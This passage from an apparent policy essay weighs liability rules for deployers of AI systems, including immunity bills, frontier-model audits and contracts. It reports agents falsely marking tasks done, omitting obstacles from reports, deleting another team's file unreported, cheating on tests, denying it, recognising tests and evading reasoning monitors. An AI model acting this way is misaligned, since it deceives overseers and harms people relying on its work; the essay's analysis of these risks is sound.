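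The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4636* (2026), introduced in March, contains almost the same presumption but doesn't specify how an injured person could rebut it. The presumption would give deployers little protection if courts accepted ordinary evidence of carelessness, but nearly as much as in Ohio if courts required proof of something worse. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before a new legislature convenes in January 2027.

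Virginia chose to study the idea first. The February version of the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 797* (2026) would have licensed IVOs without protecting anyone from lawsuits. Legislators replaced the licences with a study, and the final bill passed 84–14 and 40–0, according to Fathom (2026). The Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) required a legislative commission to report by November 1, 2026 on topics including the risks of AI, ways to measure them and the cost of a licensing scheme. Liability is not on the list of topics. Connecticut has a pilot programme, and a draft bill in Congress would create licensed verifiers for frontier developers.

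### What a deployer would do under each rule

These rules could affect a deployer's behaviour. Suppose a company uses a certified AI system to make 10,000 decisions a year. Fifty go wrong, and each mistake costs someone outside the company $100,000, or $5 million in total. The company could spend $1 million a year on staff to check the decisions, and they would catch 60 per cent of the mistakes, or 30. The other 20 would still cost $2 million. Checking is worth doing because it would prevent $3 million in harm for $1 million.

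Assume for now that everyone with a good claim sues and that courts judge the claims correctly. Under negligence law, a court would find that a reasonable company would have checked. If the company checks, it spends $1 million and owes nothing for the remaining 20 mistakes, because it took reasonable care. If it doesn't check, it owes $3 million for the mistakes that checking would have caught, so it chooses to check.

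A presumption of due care that ordinary evidence can rebut leads to the same choice, because the victims can rebut it by proving that nobody checked. California's 2025 presumption wouldn't have helped this company because it covered only developers.

Under a presumption like Ohio's, the victims have to prove something worse than carelessness. Suppose they can do this for a tenth of the avoidable harm. The company then expects to pay $300,000 if it doesn't check, which is $700,000 less than the cost of checking. With full immunity, it saves the whole $1 million by not checking.

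| Rule | Cost to the company if it checks | Cost to the company if it doesn't | Cheaper choice | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $1 million | $3 million | Check | $2 million |
| Presumption that ordinary evidence can rebut | $1 million | $3 million | Check | $2 million |
| Presumption like Ohio's | $1 million | $0.3 million | Don't check | $5 million |
| Immunity | $1 million | $0 | Don't check | $5 million |

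Ohio's rule would also discourage the company from working out these figures. If its managers wrote down that spending $1 million on checks would prevent $3 million in harm, and then decided not to check, a jury might well call them reckless. They would be safer if they had never done the calculation. The California committee made much the same point about immunity with an exception for intentional misconduct.

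The least realistic assumption is that every injured person sues. Many never do, often because they don't know a mistake was made. If less than a third of the avoidable harm leads to payment, the company expects to pay less than $1 million and has no financial reason to check, even under ordinary negligence law. Immunity would then make little difference to its behaviour.

California's evidence rule could also affect how much the company expects to pay. Suppose half of the avoidable harm normally leads to payment, or $1.5 million. If juries reject a fifth of those claims because of the audit, the company expects to pay $1.2 million and still checks. If they reject half, it expects to pay $750,000 and stops checking. The final law could therefore also weaken deployers' incentive to check if jurors give audits too much weight.

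The calculation also assumes that courts can tell which 30 mistakes the staff would have caught. Often they can't, and each victim must show that checking would probably have prevented their injury. If the staff catch 60 per cent of mistakes, all 50 victims could show this, so the company might owe $5 million. If they catch 40 per cent, the company might owe nothing, even though checking would still prevent $2 million in harm. Some states relax this rule for patients by compensating them for a lost chance of a better outcome.

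The mistakes may also cost the company money. If each one costs it more than about $33,000 in lost customers or repairs, preventing 30 of them pays for the checking, and the company will check even with full immunity. An airline has strong financial reasons to avoid crashes, but a company that screens job applicants may never hear about the good candidates it wrongly rejected.

A careful company would sometimes be right not to check. If the staff caught less than 20 per cent of the mistakes, checking would cost more than the harm it prevented. A catch rate that low is plausible, given how poorly people supervise machines they expect to work. Checking also stops being worthwhile if the system makes fewer than 17 mistakes a year, so a system that has improved enough can justify less supervision.

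The best argument for Fathom's original approach is that immunity may persuade a developer to seek verification and improve its system to pass. Suppose those improvements cut the mistakes from 50 to 15. The harm falls to $1.5 million, and nobody needs to spend money on checking. Under negligence law, the unverified system still causes $2 million in harm, and checking it costs $1 million. Immunity would be better in this case unless verification costs more than $1.5 million.

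But if the improvements cut the mistakes only to 25, checking would still prevent $1.5 million in harm at a cost of $1 million, and a company with immunity wouldn't check. Protecting only developers would give them a direct reason to seek verification and leave deployers with a reason to check. Protecting deployers as well mainly makes verified products easier to sell. That might persuade a few more developers to take part, but it seems a poor reason to stop injured people from suing a careless deployer.

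## What review of a frontier model can excuse

California's law treats an audit as evidence, and its weight depends on what the auditor examined. Reviewers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, mostly examine whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, so their findings are of limited use to a hospital or bank that wants to know whether the model will properly do the work it is needed for. None of the current reviews gives deployers legal protection.

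Suppose the hospital with the chest-scan program also uses a frontier model to build an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks using other software. The agent reads radiologists' reports and books the follow-up scans they recommend. One day it can't find a free appointment but marks the scan as booked anyway. The patient's tumour grows for months before anyone notices. When the patient sues, the hospital answers that the government, outside experts and the developer had all tested the model.

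### What the reviewers look for

President Trump signed an executive order on AI security in June 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says the order sets up a voluntary framework in which some frontier developers share models with the government before release, so officials can assess national security and cybersecurity risks. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that this access can last up to 30 days and that the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

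The government also has compulsory powers. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Lawfare reports that Anthropic had to withdraw the models and restored them on July 1. A deployer can therefore lose a model suddenly because the government has concerns about it, but a lack of government concerns gives the deployer no defence against a lawsuit.

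The governor of Illinois signed Senate Bill 315 on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to make large frontier developers hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor will check whether the developer complies with the law. The developer's main duties, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), are to publish a safety framework, send state officials summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of its own models, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The audits start on January 1, 2028, a year after most of the law takes effect, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*.

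Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, notes that Illinois largely copied California's 2025 law on frontier models. That law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, so one patient's missing appointment falls far below the threshold.

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models that pose a "systemic risk". As Kierans and colleagues explain, that risk comes from a model's capabilities, regardless of how it is used. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide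 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*, 2026). The Act also requires developers to give technical information to companies that build AI systems on their models. That information may be more useful to the hospital than the Commission's evaluation.

Developers publish their own test results in documents called system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, has long sections on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for an earlier model, also covers topics more relevant to a hospital, including answers to health questions, invented facts, hidden instructions that hijack an agent, and misbehaviour in realistic workplaces. The hospital should read these results before choosing a model, but OpenAI ran the tests on its own examples,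 without the hospital's booking software.

A system card isn't a pass certificate either. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that both new models meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry. These ratings measure how much harm the models could do without safeguards. OpenAI released the models with what it called its strongest safeguards yet.

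The hospital could still offer any of these reviews as evidence that it chose a reputable model. As in the surgical mesh case, a judge might exclude that evidence because a jury could mistake a finding about bioweapons for one about reliability.

### Amodei's proposal and the Great American AI Act

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that laws requiring developers to disclose their safety practices were no longer enough. He proposed regulating frontier models as the FAA regulates aircraft. Independent testers would examine every model above a certain size for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block the release of any model that posed an unacceptable risk in one of those areas. The testers could work for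 a government agency or for private bodies that the government authorises and inspects.

At the same time, Anthropic published more detailed terms, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduces. Evaluators would have no financial interest in the developer. They would see its unredacted risk report and publish a review of it, including any disagreement about the level of risk. A deployer could at least read that review, but would learn little from it about everyday errors.

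The proposal covers less than the comparison with the FAA suggests. Amodei's testers would look only for four kinds of disaster and would not determine whether a model is fit for ordinary work. The FAA also certifies airlines and licenses pilots, but under the proposal nobody would check the organisations that use a model.

This limit is reasonable because a single agency couldn't assess every office that uses a general-purpose model, and existing regulators already supervise hospitals and banks. But it means a deployer shouldn't treat approval under Amodei's plan the way an airline treats a type certificate.

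David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, mocked Dario Amodei's plan as a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Kahn (2026) replies that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. The nickname doesn't quite fit, because a DMV tests drivers, while Amodei's plan would not test users.

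On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Obernolte's office, frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire a licensed IVO to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks and whether those frameworks deal adequately with catastrophic risk. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, would license the IVOs. The Future of Privacy Forum says developers would need these audits every six months, and the center could order extra ones after a serious incident or a major change to a model.

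The draft gives the government no veto. Zweifel-Keegan points out in *A view from DC* that the draft relies on private audits after training and requires no federal licence to release a model. The IVOs would send their reports to the center and to any state attorney general who asks. The draft does not list deployers as recipients, so the hospital might have to rely on an audit it had never seen.

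Deployers would also remain as liable as they are now. For three years, the draft would displace state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, probably including Illinois's audit requirement. It would leave in place ordinary injury claims and state laws on the use of AI. McGuireWoods, a law firm that advises companies on the draft, warns them not to assume that using an AI tool changes who is responsible for a business decision. Courts and regulators will mainly look at what the company decided, what controls it had and what it told people.

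The draft protects the auditors (IVOs), who are, according to the sponsors' summary, "immune from claims of loss from an AI model they have audited". This is probably because a catastrophe could cost far more than any audit firm is worth, so without immunity firms might refuse the work or charge enormous fees.

But the immunity seems too broad. The summary mentions no exception for a careless audit, so an IVO that ignored obvious warning signs would owe nothing to anyone the model injured. The center could revoke an IVO's licence for lacking independence, using obsolete methods or breaking the rules. That threat might be enough to keep a firm careful if it does nothing else, but it would matter less to a large consultancy with other business. Courts protect the FAA from most claims over its inspections, but the FAA is a public agency, whereas an IVO would be paid by the developer, as TÜV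 Rheinland was paid by PIP. Congress could make IVOs liable for negligence up to the amount of their insurance, which would address the fear that lawsuits would ruin them.

### Why the findings don't carry over

Unlike the eye test IDx-DR, a frontier model has no narrow intended use. The same model may write a loan letter, a school essay and a hospital's booking requests. The draft Great American AI Act would make developers list each model's intended uses and restrictions, but a list broad enough to cover every customer would not show whether the model suits any particular customer.

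A reviewer can consider how a system is used if the law requires it. The June 2026 version of California's bill would have required auditors to judge whether a system's risk was appropriate for its purpose and for the people it affected. An auditor can't judge that from the model alone, because who is affected depends on the use. An agent that books scans, for example, affects the patients waiting for them.

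Frontier models change more often than auditors review them. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra system card on September 3, 2026 and the GPT-6.2 system card 75 days later. An annual audit can still assess a developer's procedures, which last longer than its models, but a hospital that relies on the audit may be using a version that didn't exist when the auditor visited.

The deployer then changes the system further by writing its own instructions (the prompt) and connecting its own tools. Mowshowitz relays OpenAI's finding that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. The booking agent did something similar. OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that it substantially reduced these omissions in Codex, its coding agent, by adding instructions. The hospital's agent would lack such instructions unless someone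 at the hospital wrote them, and they might not work as well for bookings as for code.

Safeguards can differ too, since a developer's chat app usually has instructions and filters that customers using the developer interface may not get. SecureBio, an independent group, reviewed biological risks in several variants that shared an underlying model but had different safeguards (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). One early variant, with its separate biological filters turned off, rarely refused requests for help with evading screening, while the variants with full production safeguards always refused. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that also refused every request.

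SecureBio's review led OpenAI to fix a weakness before release, and it took only 18 days from first access to final report. Because the variants differ, "reviewers tested GPT-6.2 Astra" doesn't fully describe what they found. The hospital would need to know which safeguards were on during the test and whether its own connection has them.

Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested. According to the system card passages that Mowshowitz discusses, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If the model behaves worse in ordinary use, which this doesn't prove, its test results will look too good. Volkswagen's engineers programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and lower their emissions during them, and regulators certified the cars for years before anyone found out. A model might learn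 something similar in training without anyone intending it.

### What an 0.8 per cent cheating rate is worth

The security company Gray Swan began publishing a different kind of test, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, on December 1, 2026. Part of it measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which is much closer to a deployer's concerns than bioweapons. An agent cheats if it fools the scoring system, defeats the purpose of its task or crosses a boundary it shouldn't. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

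The table gives some of the published rates, including those for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The last column applies each rate to 10,000 tasks, about as many as the hospital's booking agent handles in a year.

| Model | Share of test runs with cheating | Cases in 10,000 tasks at that rate |
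|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 80 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 110 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 410 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 800 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 1,860 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 5,090 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 6,280 |

On these figures, the hospital would expect 330 fewer cases a year with GPT-6.2 Astra than with Claude Fable 5.2. The developer's name is not a reliable guide to how often a model cheats, because Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often as its Gemini 4 Neon.

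But the hospital's actual number of cases could be far from 80, because each rate is an average over only 25 scenarios. If a model cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24, its average would be 0.8 per cent. The hospital could then expect 2,000 cases a year if its bookings resembled that one scenario, and might see none if they resembled the others. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train models on them. This makes the scores more trustworthy, but the hospital can't easily tell which scenarios its work resembles.

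The test rate could be higher than the rate in a deployment that offers few opportunities to cheat. It could be lower than the deployment rate if the model recognises the test, or if the hospital's prompt puts more pressure on the model to report success.

Another test found higher rates, which may partly reflect its method and tasks. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counted runs in which models broke the rules of its cybersecurity exercises or went outside their scope. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1 per cent), while Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate of the five models, at 7.8 per cent. Those models were older than GPT-6.2 Astra and the tasks involved hacking, so the higher rates can't be attributed to any single cause. The institute treats the rates as minimums because its automated monitor may have missed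 some cases. The models also didn't always admit to cheating when researchers asked them, so the hospital can't rely on asking its agent whether it cheated.

Cheating is also only one way for an agent to fail. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, on the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects users' complaints about AI agents, sorted by a language model. Of 3,607 reports, it classes 6 per cent as this kind of cheating, 17 per cent as destructive actions and 43 per cent as overeagerness (a report can be in several categories). It rates 121 as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and we can't calculate failure rates from them without knowing how many tasks went well. Still, a hospital that looked only at cheating would probably miss much of what could go wrong.

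A careful hospital would use the tracker to make a shortlist, and would need a very good reason to include a model that cheated in half its test runs. It would then try the agent on its own reports, with its own prompt and tools, and have someone check the results. If the staff checked 375 bookings and found no cheating, the hospital could be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below 0.8 per cent, as long as later bookings were similar and the checks were reliable. At two minutes each, the checks would take twelve and a half hours. The hospital would have to repeat at least some of them whenever the developer changed the model.

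The trial could deliberately include some opportunities to cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) puts detectable shortcuts into coding tasks so that software can identify cheating without a person's or another model's judgement. It also tests whether warnings in the prompt prevent cheating, including through shortcuts the warnings don't mention. The hospital could similarly give the agent some reports for which no appointment is available and check whether it says so.

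Best of all, the hospital could use a simple program to compare every scan marked "booked" with its appointment calendar each night. If there were 80 false bookings a year, staff could then fix each one with a phone call before a patient was left waiting for a scan that nobody had arranged. The hospital should also limit the agent's permissions, for example so that it can't delete appointments to make room.

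If a hospital did none of this, the published rate would support its choice of GPT-6.2 Astra over most other models. But it would also help the patient prove that the hospital should have expected some false bookings and had no way of finding them.

### Contracts, insurance and private standards

For now, contracts and insurance mostly determine who ultimately bears the loss. McGuireWoods advises companies to tighten their contracts with AI vendors on audit rights, use of data, notice of incidents and the division of risk. Notice may be the most useful of these to the booking department, because the hospital can't repeat its trial after an update it doesn't know about. A large hospital group may be able to negotiate such terms, but a small clinic usually has to accept the vendor's standard ones.

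Standard terms tend to favour the vendor. Model developers commonly promise to defend business customers against claims that the model's output infringes someone's copyright. They rarely promise the same for injuries caused by wrong output, and they commonly cap their total liability at about a year's fees. Suppose the hospital pays $60,000 a year for the model and owes the patient $1 million. Even if the developer broke the contract, the hospital might recover only $60,000. Digital Diagnostics could offer much better terms for its eye test because it knew exactly how clinics would use it, while the developer of a general-purpose model knows much less about how its customers use it.

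Many deployers buy a finished agent from a smaller company that built it on someone else's model. That company may offer a broader indemnity to win business. But if it has little money and no suitable insurance, the indemnity could be worthless after a serious injury. Its own contract with the model's developer probably has a low liability cap too.

The hospital's insurance might cover the claim. Malpractice policies insure against negligent care and often don't mention software, so an insurer may have to pay for an AI error that a doctor should have caught. It is less clear whether these policies cover errors by an administrative agent when no doctor is involved. General business policies are becoming less reliable as cover for such errors. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. If an insurer has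 adopted one, the hospital's general policy might not cover a patient injured because of the agent.

Some insurers now sell separate cover for AI errors after assessing the system. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, developed AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents that covers areas including security, reliability, safety and accountability. Companies that sell agents can have them tested against the standard and buy insurance linked to the result. This has two advantages over a frontier-model audit. The testers examine the agent with its tools and instructions, and the insurer has its own money at stake, which was LawAI's reason for preferring insurance to audits.

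AIUC-1 certification still wouldn't show whether the booking agent works at this hospital, because the hospital may connect it to different software or give it more permissions than the testers did. The insurance pays only for losses listed in the policy, up to its limit, and may cover the agent's seller but not the hospital.

No law gives a hospital immunity for buying an agent that meets the AIUC-1 standard, but a court could still consider the standard as evidence of reasonable care. Kierans and colleagues make this argument about the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US government's standards agency. If they are right, such standards will help deployers that follow them and hurt some that don't.

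### Small deployers that can't test a model

A clinic with two doctors and a receptionist can't do what the hospital did. If it arranges 300 follow-up scans a year, checking 375 bookings would take fifteen months, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by then. The clinic can't negotiate a better contract or inspect the model's training, and one large verdict could close it. Yet the agent might be better than an overworked receptionist at remembering follow-up scans, so patients could lose out if fear of lawsuits kept the clinic from using it. Large hospital chains could bear the risk, which would give them an advantage over small practices even if their care was no better.

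On this view, the law should let the clinic rely on experts' review of the model because the clinic has nothing else to rely on. The two family doctors in Sampson were in a similar position, although they could use their medical training to question their software's result.

Negligence law already allows for much of this, since courts are unlikely to expect a receptionist to run a statistical trial. But she can check the calendar once a week to see whether the scans marked "booked" are there. A defence based on review of the model would excuse the clinic for skipping that simple check, even though the reviewers made no finding about it.

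The argument for immunity based on the cost of a lawsuit is harder to answer. A careful clinic may spend years and a great deal of its insurer's money proving that it was careful. Immunity would end the case at once, but it would do the same for a careless clinic. The injured patient is usually even less able than the clinic to test a model, negotiate a contract or absorb a large loss.

Small deployers could also share the testing. If 50 clinics used the same agent with the same settings, each would need to check only seven or eight bookings to reach a combined 375. A medical society, an insurer or the agent's seller could organise this and tell every clinic when an update made the results outdated. The clinics would have to give up some freedom to customise the agent, since testing one configuration gives little evidence about another.

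A deployer's size is a poor measure of the harm it can do. A company with five employees can use agents to screen a million job applicants, and a large company could set up a small subsidiary to run its agents. Any special protection for small deployers would therefore have to depend on the number of decisions and their stakes, as well as the number of staff.

A cap on damages would be less drastic than immunity. Kierans and colleagues suggest linking certification of frontier developers to liability caps, as the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 does for American nuclear power. That law limits liability for a nuclear accident to the industry's available insurance, which helps victims get paid quickly but doesn't make an accident less harmful. A similar cap for small clinics would keep them open and still let patients claim on the clinics' insurance. But if a clinic had $1 million of cover and its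 mistake cost a patient $3 million, the patient would bear the other $2 million unless the developer or someone else was liable.
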